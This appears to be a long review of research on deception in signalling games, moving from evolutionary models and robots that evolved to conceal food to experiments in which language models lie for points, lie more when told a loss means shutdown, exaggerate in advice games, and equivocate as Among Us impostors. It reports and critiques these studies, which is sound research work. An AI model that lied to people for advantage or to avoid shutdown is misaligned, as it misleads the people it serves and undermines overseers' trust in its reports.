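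The average time before the population froze grew in proportion to its size. This is quick compared with games that have a stable mixture, where the time typically grows exponentially with population size.

### Why less at stake can be better

The role with more at stake changes faster and tends to lose its variety first. If the receivers' stake is ten times the senders', and 60% of senders again start as liars and 60% of receivers as believers, the share of believers swings between about 20% and 80%, while the share of liars stays between about 40% and 60%. Chance is therefore more likely to eliminate one of the receivers' habits than one of the senders', and the senders can then exploit the habit that remains.

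*When Less is More* takes its title from the finding that, when the stakes are unequal, the role with less at stake wins more often. Its probability of winning approaches 1 as the population grows. With equal stakes and an even start, each of the four possible final combinations occurs in a quarter of the runs. Only the ratio of the stakes matters, so multiplying all the payoffs by 100 would not change the results.

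Larger stakes for the senders affect which side wins, but they do not make lying more common. From an even start, the two outcomes in which senders win, liars facing believers and truth-tellers facing disbelievers, are equally likely. The two in which receivers win, liars facing disbelievers and truth-tellers facing believers, are also equally likely. The senders therefore all end up as liars in half of the runs, whatever the stakes.

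A habit that starts out rare can also have an advantage. Suppose only 10% of receivers believe at first and senders change much faster than receivers. Truth-telling works against the many disbelievers, so truth-tellers quickly take over among senders, and the few believers then spread through the whole receiver population. This effect fades slowly as the population grows.

The result in the paper's title depends on two assumptions. The first is that a player with twice as much at stake is twice as likely to copy another, and that the same scale applies to senders and receivers. If losers in each role always copied winners, both roles would change at the same speed and neither would have an advantage. The second is that nobody retries a strategy that has died out. When every sender lies and every receiver believes, a single receiver who tried disbelieving would win each round, and others would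 copy her.

Vieira and Fontanari suggest that the result favours subtle, low-risk manipulation over high-stakes deception on social media. The model gives little support for this, because its lies do not differ in subtlety or risk, and its senders win by telling the truth as often as by lying.

### Robots that can light up or stay dark

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) studied senders that could choose to send no signal, unlike those in the coin-toss game, which have to report something. The researchers simulated groups of ten wheeled robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for every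 twentieth at the poison.

Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that attracted others to the food could lose its own place.

A small neural network controlled each robot's movement and light. An artificial genome set the strengths of the network's 30 connections, which, unlike those in the circle game, could not change during a robot's life. The researchers began with random genomes, tested 100 groups, and bred the next generation from the most successful fifth by recombining and mutating their genomes. They repeated this for 500 generations. Real robots given evolved genomes behaved as the simulated robots had.

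The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, 20 times each. The robots in a group were either clones or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or all members of the best groups. Clones have little reason to compete, since helping another clone helps spread their shared genome. Selecting whole groups also reduces conflict within them.

In the three versions with clones, group selection or both, useful signals evolved, and robots with working lights scored higher than robots with disabled lights. With both, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. These are two signalling systems in Lewis's sense, but the food signal worked better. No run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because a robot that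 changed only its signal or only its response would no longer have matched the others.

The fourth version combined unrelated robots with individual selection, so each robot did best by keeping its food to itself. The robots tended to light up away from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this signaling a deceptive strategy that drew competitors away from the food. The ability to signal lowered the robots' average score, by 4.7% according to Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009).

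### From false signals to hidden information

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, returned to the fourth version to study how the behaviour had developed. They first made robots switch their lights on at random half of the time, wherever they were. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, which concentrated the light there. From the tenth generation on, robots were significantly attracted to blue light, although no robot was signalling. The light was a cue, which is information that an animal or robot reveals as a side effect of doing something else.

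To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and recorded the share of the time, p, that the food lay in each. Their index is

I = 1 − H / log 4, where H = −Σ p log p.

It is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters and 1 if the food is always in the quarter with the same rank.

When the researchers let the use of the light evolve, the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. Robots were now using their lights less, especially near the food, and after generation 52 they were less likely to light up there than near the poison. The change was mainly that they lit up less near the food, rather than more in other places, as decoys would be expected to do.

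The robots never completely stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback effect. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond less to it. A robot that lights up near food then attracts fewer competitors, so selection against doing so weakens, and mutations keep bringing the behaviour back. One piece of the evidence is rather weak, since the expected link between attraction to the light and selection against lighting up near food was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

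Mutation only partly explained why some information survived. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near food a third less often, but the light revealed as much as before because more robots crowded around the food. With fewer harmful mutations, they were better at finding it.

Robots crowded around food can reveal its location even if each keeps its light off most of the time. Suppose eight robots are at the food, each lit 13% of the time (the average in the experiment), and the other two roam the arena, lit half the time. On average, about one light is on at the food and one elsewhere. But the food area covers only about 2% of the floor, so blue light is far more concentrated there, and approaching it is still worthwhile.

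This helps to explain why the robots kept following a light that their rivals had a strong incentive to make useless. The index alone does not show that the light still led to food, since it would also be high if the light reliably led away from food. The scores in Mitri's thesis are better evidence, because the most successful robots were slightly attracted to blue light.

Mitri concluded that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. She reserves the term "deception" for signals that leave the receiver worse off than if it had not perceived them, such as the false alarm calls that great tits use to scare others away from crowded food. National Geographic kept the older interpretation in its headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

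By her own definition, however, the case is less clear than her conclusion suggests. A follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), found that unrelated robots scored lower on average than similar robots that were blind to blue light, so seeing the signals had left them worse off. The thesis attributes the lower scores to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to the light, which scored about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for the most successful. But a group that small would lower the average by only about 2%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss. The behaviour of the robots at the food was concealment, even if the light also misled some of the others.

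The follow-up also varied the degree of conflict by testing groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, with 30 runs at each level. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food. Deducting a few points for using the light did not change this pattern. Among unrelated robots, the light was even less reliable than among the blind robots, whose signals could not affect anyone. Selection had therefore reduced reliability below the level that crowding alone would produce.

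### Why silence won over lying

The robots' bodies made it easier to hide the food's location than to lie about it. A blue light marks the robot's own position, so a robot at the food can reveal the location or go dark, but it cannot point somewhere else. To shine its light in a false location, it would have to leave the food and give up points.

A false beacon would also be open to exploitation. If robots lit up only in the wrong places, any mutant that avoided blue light would find food faster, and its descendants would spread. The poison-signalling populations show that robots can evolve this response. Consistent lying has the same weakness in the coin-toss game, because receivers who assume the opposite of every message learn as much as they would from truth-tellers. Robots that stay dark give searching robots much less information to exploit in this way.

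Silence would not have the same appeal in the coin-toss game. If a silent sender left the receiver to guess at random, it would average (v − w)/2 points whatever the share of believers. Lying earns more than that when most receivers believe the sender, and telling the truth earns more when most disbelieve, so silence would never earn more than both.

In both cases, selection on the senders weakens as their messages lose influence. The robots settled near the balance point because mutation kept restoring a little of the behaviour that selection removed. The coin-toss population has no mutation and swings past its balance point until chance removes a habit. Each robot's genome controlled both the light and the response to it, so there were no separate sender and receiver populations, and the robot experiment cannot test whether the role with less at stake tends to win.

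### Agents that reason about what others believe

A coin-toss sender can be said to lie in the minimal sense, because it has seen the toss and reports the opposite. But it does this because it copied a winner, and it has no information about whether the receiver is a believer. The robots have even less information about each other, since their networks have no part that represents what another robot has seen or will conclude. A robot that keeps its light off at the food also makes no statement.

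The spread of a misleading habit is therefore not evidence that any agent intended to mislead. Agents that could anticipate how receivers would respond also might not follow the same cycles. A sender that knew most receivers were about to become suspicious could switch to the truth before it started losing. It could also lie to a trusting receiver and tell a suspicious one the truth, as some of the people in the card experiments did. A liar in the coin-toss population instead lies to everyone it meets until it copies another sender.

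An experimenter could test whether a sender reasons about the receiver's beliefs by changing what the receiver knows while keeping the payoffs the same. A sender that does would have no reason to lie about a coin the receiver has already seen. A robot that evolved to keep its light off at the food would do so even if every other robot were blind, because it cannot detect whether they can see it.

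## Language models and dialogue agents as senders

A language model starts with ordinary English, whereas the senders in the last two sections began with meaningless symbols, a light or a single fixed habit. An experimenter can describe a game to it in a paragraph, and if it then names the wrong card, its statement is false in the usual sense of the words. Most experiments with language models as senders date from 2025 and 2026. An older experiment used purpose-built dialogue programs and also involved a secret, a questioner and an answerer who might be hostile.

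### A hostile answerer in a picture-guessing game

In *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, Sicilia, Healy and colleagues (2022) adapted GuessWhat?!, a game in which two players look at the same picture. One player, the answerer, knows which object in the picture is the target. The other, the questioner, asks questions that can be answered with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and then picks an object from a list. The answerer always helps in the original game, but in the adapted version it is sometimes hostile and tries to make the questioner pick a wrong object. The questioner also has to guess which kind of partner it has.

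To collect examples of deception, the researchers paid people online to mislead a questioning program, and recorded 3,746 games. The program found the target in 19% of them, while similar programs had found it in 52.3% of games with an honest answering program. The two tests used different dialogues, so the comparison is rough, but the questioner clearly tended to treat false answers as true, because it had learned the game only from honest dialogues.

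People gave misleading answers in three main ways. Some gave the same answer to every question, which happened in 19% of the games. Some worked out the true answer and gave the opposite. Others picked a different object in the picture and answered as if that were the target.

As in the card game, giving the same answer every time amounts to babbling, which gives the questioner no information. If the answerer always gives the opposite of the true answer, a questioner who knows this can reverse the answers and lose no information. Answers about a different object are harder to undo. If the target is a dining table and the answerer describes an orange, the answers are consistent with each other and lead to the orange. Reversing them all doesn't help, because some are also true of the table.

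Sicilia and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the hostile participants. A questioner missed the target in about 49% of games when an honest program answered and in about 76% when the hostile network did. The hostile network did slightly better when it could see the earlier questions and answers. Unlike an honest program, which needs only the target and the current question, a deceptive one also has to keep its answers consistent with each other.

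To learn to detect hostile partners, the questioner played simulated games of five questions against both kinds of answerer. A second network learned to tell the two apart from the same dialogues. The researchers tried rewarding the questioner only for finding the object, only for identifying the kind of partner, or for both. Rewarding it only for finding the object also made hostile partners easier to detect than without this extra training. Rewarding it only for detection made it bad at finding objects, and little better than random guessing when most partners were hostile.

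Sicilia and colleagues explain this by arguing that hostile partners reveal themselves by preventing progress. Their proof uses a simple detector that runs two guessing programs on the same dialogue and reports a hostile partner if they name different objects. Two good guessers both find the target when the answers are honest, but misleading answers can fool one and not the other. The detector needs guessers that rarely fail with an honest partner, and the one in the experiment failed about half of the time. The proof guarantees little at that failure rate, so the support for the idea comes from the experiment.

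### Instructions, roles and payoffs

The people in that experiment lied because the researchers asked them to, and the program copied them. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, note that researchers have often told language models to deceive, too. In one experiment they cite, the prompt told GPT-4 to pass as a person, and with the best prompt it fooled people 54% of the time. Such experiments show that a model can deceive when told to, but not whether it would do so without the instruction.

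In role-assigned lying, the prompt gives the model a role that is hard to play honestly. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden group of Fascists plays against a Liberal majority. The model plays the Fascist leader and reads an invented transcript that stops in the sixth round, when the other players demand to know which side it is on. It has no instruction to lie, but it will probably lose if it admits the truth and may win if it claims to be a Liberal. The game has a law against lying, but the president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

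In incentive-driven lying, the prompt gives the rules and the payoffs, and the model has to infer that a false statement would help it. This is the closest equivalent to Wagner's card game. The prompt usually also tells the model to score as many points as it can, but it gives no instruction about lying.

Permitting an agent to lie is less direct than instructing it to lie, but more direct than only rewarding it for lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about sustainability in which agents declared what they would do on their next turn. Without permission to lie, 44% of the declarations did not match what the agents then did, compared with 65% with permission. Some agents may have changed their minds after declaring their plans, but that cannot easily explain why permission to lie made mismatches so much more common.

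### A secret choice and twenty points

Taylor and Bergen tested whether models lie without instructions or permission, using a game in which the hidden fact is the model's own choice. The model secretly chooses A or B and then writes a message to Player 1, who chooses next. The model earns 20 points if the two choices match, and otherwise Player 1 earns them. The prompt contains two instructions for the model to maximize its own points and no mention of deception.

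Suppose the model has chosen A and writes that it has chosen B. Player 1 wants to choose a different letter from the model, so if she believes the message, she picks A and the model wins. If the model had told the truth, she would have picked B and the model would have lost. As in the card game, lying is therefore better if she believes more than half of the messages.

The researchers measured only whether the message contradicted the choice, so they did not need a real Player 1. They tested 18 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family to 2025 open models such as GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3 30B. Each model played the competitive game 144 times and each of four altered versions 144 times. A human rater and another language model classified the messages, and a second person settled most of their disagreements.

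| Change to the competitive game | Models that contradicted their choice significantly less often after the change |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by both choosing A | 4 of 18 |
| Player 1 chooses before the model sends its message | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

Every model sent some false messages in at least one version. The change in turn order is the most informative test because it keeps the payoffs the same but delivers the message after Player 1 has chosen, when it can't affect the result. Eleven models lied less often when lying was useless. Careless or random messages would not produce that difference.

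The cooperative version gave a weaker result, and its false messages are hard to explain by self-interest. In this version, A is best for both players if both choose it, while B is a safe option that earns the same whatever the other player does. The models said A after choosing B in 244 trials and said B after choosing A in 66. Saying A after choosing B gains the model nothing, and a partner who trusted the message would choose A and lose out. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, which would explain why they chose B but not why they said A.

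In the competitive game, the highest rate of false messages from any model was about 50%. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideal sender facing an ideal receiver would also lie half of the time, but they say it would take much stronger evidence to show that the models reason this way. A model whose messages were unrelated to its choices would also reach 50%. The altered versions matter because the rate alone can't distinguish good strategy from noise.

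### Whether larger stakes produce more lies

Taylor and Bergen compared a stake of 20 points with no stake. Their results show that many models respond to an incentive, but not whether they respond to its size. In the card game, the size of the stakes doesn't change which policy is better unless lying carries a penalty of its own.

Honesty training might act like a fixed penalty on lying. If Player 1 believes 80% of the messages, lying earns 12 points more on average than telling the truth when the stake is 20. A model trained to behave as though each lie lost it 15 points would tell the truth at that stake. At a stake of 40, lying earns 24 points more, so the same model would lie. Raising the stake step by step would show whether there is a threshold above which the model starts to lie.

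*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this test, using a version of Twenty Questions in which the model picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After a few general questions, the researchers copied the conversation once for each object that still fitted the answers, and asked about a different object in each copy. An honest model says "yes" in exactly one copy. The researchers counted a game as deceptive if the model said "no" in every copy.

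Each copy resembles the game in which Wagner's robot announced whether a guess was right, since the user depends on the model for that information. But the rules here were stricter, requiring the model to keep its object fixed and making the game invalid if it denied every object on the list. Each model played about 300 games in each of three conditions. In one, the prompt did not mention losing. In another, it said that the model would lose if the user got a "yes" to a question naming its object. In the third, it said that a loss would lead to the model's immediate termination and shutdown.

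| Model | No mention of losing | Stated loss | Threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The prospect of losing the game had little effect on any of the models, while the threat had a large effect on two of them. This is consistent with an aversion to lying that only a large stake can outweigh. But the threat turns the game into a story about a machine's survival, and a model may be responding to the story rather than the stake. The test also counts a model as deceptive if it switches to another object, because that too can produce a "no" in every copy. Switching breaks the rules, but the "no" is then true of the new object. The experiment did not include the successors to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google had already released when these results appeared in March 2026.

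*Truthful AI Advisors* strengthens the incentive in another way, by increasing the degree of conflict in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gives the model the hidden number, the payoff rule and the sender's upward bias. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12, with 200 hidden numbers for each combination of model, bias and prompt. The first four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which makes this the most recent set of models in any of these experiments. The eight models sent a total of 39,569 messages.

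The models usually stated the hidden number plus the bias, so they departed further from the truth as the conflict grew. With no bias, they stated the exact number. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of the hidden number plus 0.01.

If the hidden number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, a sender that adds the full bias says 0.62, which is the receiver's choice that would be best for the sender. Once the receiver has learned to subtract the bias, it chooses 0.50 and the sender loses 0.12², or 0.0144. The models behaved as if the receiver would not correct for the exaggeration, but the receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that did.

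These numbers may not be lies. Most of the messages were bare numbers, so a message of 0.62 may be a false report of the hidden number or an honest request for the choice that the sender prefers. The results from different prompts give some support to the second reading. Telling a model that honesty was important had almost no effect compared with telling it to maximise its own payoff, which would be surprising if the model were using its number to misreport the hidden one.

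### Whether better reasoners lie more

Taylor and Bergen gave the same models two reasoning tests, one about causes and one about working out who in a group is telling the truth. They also calculated how much more often each model sent false messages in the competitive game than in an altered version. This difference measures whether a model lies more when lying could help, rather than how often it lies overall. Models that reasoned better tended to have larger differences. Of the six correlations they calculated for the altered payoffs and turn order, four were statistically significant, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.59.

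In two pairs of related models, the reasoning model sent substantially more false messages in the competitive game than its ordinary counterpart. One pair consists of the ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B and a version that its developer trained to reason at length before answering. Mistral Small and Magistral form a similar pair. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the four Gemma 3 models, which differ mainly in size, showed no regular pattern.

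This evidence is only correlational. Reasoning models also get more training than ordinary ones and may follow instructions better, including the instruction to maximise their own points. A developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the reasoning stage to find out which difference matters.

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the four newer models in *Truthful AI Advisors*, all reasoning models, usually added the bias to their messages, just as the older models did. When the prompt also gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, the newer models stated one of the correct intervals in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older ones almost never did. The newer models could therefore produce the vague messages that the theory predicts, but did not do so without that information.

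Being vague would not have benefited the models either. With a bias of 0.12, the equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.26. A sender who names only the interval loses about 0.050 on average, compared with 0.014 for one who exaggerates and whose receiver corrects for it exactly. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. A good reasoner has no motive to be vague in this game, but in Taylor and Bergen's game it has a motive to lie if it expects to be believed. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that better reasoning makes a model less honest in general.

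### Misunderstanding, role-play and trained honesty

A model may send a false message because it has misunderstood the game. In Taylor and Bergen's experiments, 11 models responded to a change in turn order, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation for those models. Misunderstanding can also produce honest messages. A model that overlooked Player 1's payoffs might announce its real choice in the hope that Player 1 would match it.

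*Truthful AI Advisors* also tests whether each model can identify, outside the game, which choice the receiver would prefer and which the sender would prefer. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 tests and the others in 39 of 60. Llama 3.3 70B was responsible for most of the failures. It also broke the message format rules so often that the researchers left it out of the combined results. The other models added the bias even though most of them understood whom it would benefit.

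Taylor and Bergen found signs that what the receiver knows also matters. When they told Llama 3 70B more about what Player 1 knew, its rate of false messages in the competitive game fell significantly. This resembles the test at the end of the last section, which changes the receiver's knowledge and leaves the payoffs alone. The result comes from one model and one change in wording, so it can't show whether the model took Player 1's beliefs into account or the extra sentences cleared up a misunderstanding.

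Some contradictions between words and actions may not involve deception. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six multiplayer games. Each model saw every player's public announcement, including one attributed to the model itself, and then privately chose an action. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit from breaking an announcement.

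However, the researchers wrote the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. As a result, no model had decided to say anything false. A model that ignored its own announcement would break it often. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. If all announcements are equally common, such a model would break half of them in the first group and five sixths in the second, which averages two thirds. The observed rate is lower.

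The models' written reasoning also suggests inattention more than deceit. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model did not do what it had announced. For most of the nine models, GPT-5.1 usually found no acknowledgement of the mismatch. Written reasoning may leave out part of what produced the choice, so this is not proof. Taylor and Bergen found that four reasoning models wrote more before sending a false message than before sending a true one, but words such as "mislead" and "trick" were not consistently more common before false messages.

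Role-play is harder to rule out. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge that a model may recognise the structure of a signalling game from its training data and adopt a deceptive persona. In their prompt, they call the situation a game and tell the model to look after its own score, and many people would feel free to bluff under those conditions. Changing the turn order doesn't settle the question, because a model playing a shrewd competitor would also stop lying when the message arrived too late. A better test would put the same payoffs into an ordinary task, with nothing to suggest a game. Taylor and Bergen also call for experiments in realistic settings.

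Trained honesty could explain why most models tell the truth when nothing is at stake. None of the three models in *Lying to Win* denied every object when the prompt did not mention losing. The effect of the sentence saying that lying is morally wrong also fits this explanation, since the sentence could make models more reluctant to lie. It eliminated false messages from GPT-4 Turbo in Taylor and Bergen's competitive game, but Llama 3 70B still sent them fairly often.

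The sentence also shows the model what the experimenter wants, so obedience would explain the result equally well. Keeping the sentence but raising the stakes could show whether the model follows a rule against lying or weighs lying against other consequences, since only a model that weighs them should lie once the stakes are high enough. GPT-4o never lied under the shutdown threat, but Marioriyad and colleagues used only that one threat, so a stronger one might have made it lie.

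The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* revealed far more in their messages than the equilibrium predicts. On a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for complete information, their messages averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. This doesn't show that the models were unusually honest, because the receiver corrected for exaggeration, which made revealing the number the more profitable policy. The researchers conclude that the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness were more profitable.

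### What impostors say in Among Us

In all of these games, the model makes one choice or answers one question at a time. In a longer conversation, it can also mislead by leaving something out or being vague. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied this in a text version of the computer game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who try to finish a set of tasks. The rest are secret impostors, who kill crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whether to eject a player.

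Copies of Llama 3.2 played all the characters in 1,100 games of four to eight players each. The prompt tells impostors their role and their goal, which they can hardly achieve if they admit who they are, so their lying comes with the role they are assigned.

Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving out an important fact) and equivocation (saying something vague or evasive). An impostor that has just killed someone might falsify by claiming to have been in another room, conceal by mentioning only the tasks it has finished, or equivocate by saying it was somewhere nearby but saw nothing clearly. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6% were incomplete or impossible to classify.

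The suggested explanation is that training penalises outright falsehoods but leaves vague answers alone or even rewards them. The students who could give vague reports about their numbers also lied less and gave less information. But the experiment did not compare models with and without such training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Another possible explanation for much of the pattern is that the agents rarely stated facts, which gave them few chances to state false ones. About 98% of their utterances were requests or proposals, such as a suggestion that everyone check a particular room, and these are neither true nor false. Impostors made factual claims in 1.7% of their utterances and crewmates in 0.5%.

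The classification adds to the uncertainty because none of the four labels is for honest statements. If Gemini had to label every utterance, ordinary vagueness would count as equivocation. In a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. This shows that Gemini applied the labels much as people did, but it does not show that the vague statements were attempts to mislead.

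The mix of falsification, concealment and equivocation did not differ significantly between winning and losing games, and the number of statements of each kind did not predict the result. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. The correlation could also arise because games with more ejections have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind.

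Impostors still won more often than crewmates, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors. The crew's chances improved when it ejected more players, but not when it held more or longer discussions. An impostor therefore doesn't have to convince anyone of a false story if the others fail to agree on whom to eject.

Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and Milkowski and Weninger leave open whether other models would behave the same way. Earlier research they cite found that reasoning models in such games are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If so, using a stronger model in every role might help the impostors deceive more than it helps the crew catch them.

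## How people respond to robots that deceive them in games

Wagner's robot and most of the language models never played against a person who was trying to win. Other researchers have had people play against deceptive robots, or watch them, and then asked the people for their opinions. Most of these robots deceived by moving rather than speaking, heading for one target and then switching to another.

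### How often a feint works

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) gave a robot a way to predict which goal an observer would infer from its movements. They assumed that the observer expects an efficient path, so a goal seems less likely the more the robot has strayed from an efficient route to it. If D is the effort the robot would have wasted so far if it were heading for a particular goal, the observer's probability for that goal is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−D).

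Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for either of two bottles, and an observer thinks them equally likely. The arm moves straight towards the left bottle, which wastes no effort if that bottle is its goal and, say, 2 units if the right one is. The observer gives the left bottle a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. To deceive the observer, the robot chooses the path that keeps the probability she gives its real goal as low as possible over the whole movement. This path exaggerates the approach to the false goal and swings over to the real one near the end. Six volunteers who designed deceptive paths by hand used the same strategy in 67% of cases.

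In an online test, 234 people each watched a clip of a disc moving across a screen and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. Deceptive paths from a model, a volunteer and a professional animator all fooled significantly more people than a straight path did. The model's path lost much of its effect near the end, when 65% of viewers named the right goal. The volunteer's path, which hovered around the false goal first, fooled people for longer. A real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles also misled viewers.

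Dragan and colleagues then tested whether people would learn. In each of six rounds, 51 people guessed the goal when the disc was halfway along its path and then saw where it went. The researchers modelled this as a zero-sum game like the competitive card game.

In the first round, a path exaggerated towards the false goal fooled everyone, while an ambiguous path between the two goals fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than the exaggerated path did when the robot used it every time. Across all six rounds, the number of people fooled did not differ significantly between the two.

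The most successful robot pointed to the false goal in the first round and then pointed at random to either the false goal or the real one, as equilibrium play requires. People still tended to believe it in the sixth round. Some of its lead came from luck, because it pointed to the false goal in four of the six rounds. A person who always believed it would have been wrong four times, rather than three if the signals had split evenly. But its two honest signals probably helped to stop people from learning to assume the opposite of what it signalled. Dragan and colleagues expect its advantage over the ambiguous path to disappear in a much longer game.

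### Whether feints make a robot a better opponent

At the Politecnico di Milano, 78 people played a faster game, one at a time, against a mobile robot. De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues describe the game in *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*. It takes place on a field four metres square with a tower in each corner. The robot tries to knock over a tower. The player wins by securing all four towers, each by holding down its button for ten seconds in total. The player can also stand in the robot's way, since it avoids running into people.

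The robot rates each tower by how much closer it is to the robot than to the player. It also keeps updating an outcome matrix for each side and scores the situation for dependence and conflict, much as Wagner and Arkin's program did. When both scores pass cut-offs the researchers set by trial and error, the robot feints. It picks the two towers that would benefit it most, pretends to attack the one the player has more reason to defend, and attacks the other.

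The researchers compared three versions, with 26 players each. In the static version, the robot followed a preset path at constant speed and turned late towards its real target. In the dynamic version, it drove to a turning point, then swerved and accelerated. In the basic version, it never feinted. The researchers did not mention deception to the players, although some may have watched earlier games.

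Players noticed the feints, and those who faced either feinting robot agreed more strongly that they had fun than those who faced the basic one. The effect on fun was modest, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for noticing the feints. Players who faced the basic robot also tended to say they would have enjoyed the game more with feints.

The results were less certain for the statement "The robot wanted to win", which the researchers used to measure perceived rationality. Most players in both feinting groups agreed with it, while some in the basic group disagreed. The paper reports a significant difference from the basic version only for the static feints. However, the two p-values appear to be swapped, because the dynamic version has both the larger test statistic (2.41 against 2.09) and the larger p-value (0.055 against 0.048). The significant difference was therefore probably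 for the dynamic feints. Both p-values are so close to the usual limit of 0.05 that they are better treated as weak evidence of similar strength.

Feinting also changed who won. Most people beat the basic robot, people and the static robot won equally often, and the dynamic robot won most of its games. The added difficulty, rather than the deception itself, may be why players enjoyed the game and thought the robot wanted to win. Testing an honest robot that won as often as the feinting ones would help distinguish the effects of difficulty and deception. The researchers could have built one by raising the robot's speed limit, which they set at 0.7 metres per second although the robot could reach 1.

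### Whether people think the robot meant it

People who lose to a robot's feint don't always think the robot planned it. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play against a robot arm, trying to grab the bottle it was reaching for. The arm moved directly to its bottle in two practice rounds, then deceived the players in the next round. Seven players thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two credited a programmer with designing the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons.

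People are much more willing to call a robot a liar when someone tells them what it was thinking. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked 333 people about a hotel receptionist named Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In every version of the story, roughly three quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human on a seven-point scale.

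In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken knowing, so Ken's statement was accidentally true. Even so, 75% of participants said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants blamed both less in this version, again about equally.

But participants learned from the story that the robot could make its own decisions and believed the opposite of what it said. Real players usually have to infer both from the robot's behaviour, and five of Dragan's 12 players did not make that inference. The two results are compatible if people judge robots and humans similarly once they recognise a lie, but find a robot's lies harder to recognise.

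A study at Yale, which compared people's judgements of cheating by a person and by a robot, gives some support to this. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed videos of Battleship, a board game in which players try to hit each other's hidden ships. The player whom the viewers rated was either a person or a NAO, the type of robot that Wagner used. Each viewer saw this player win one game honestly and another by moving a ship out of the way and calling a hit a miss. After exclusions, 179 online viewers remained, and they gave these average ratings out of 7:

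| | Honest person | Cheating person | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating raised the person's intentionality rating by 0.79 and the robot's by only 0.38. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers held the robot less accountable. But the difference between those increases was not statistically significant, viewers may have found the question confusing, and the study did not ask about blame. Kneer asked about blame directly, so that study is better evidence on blame, though it used a written story.

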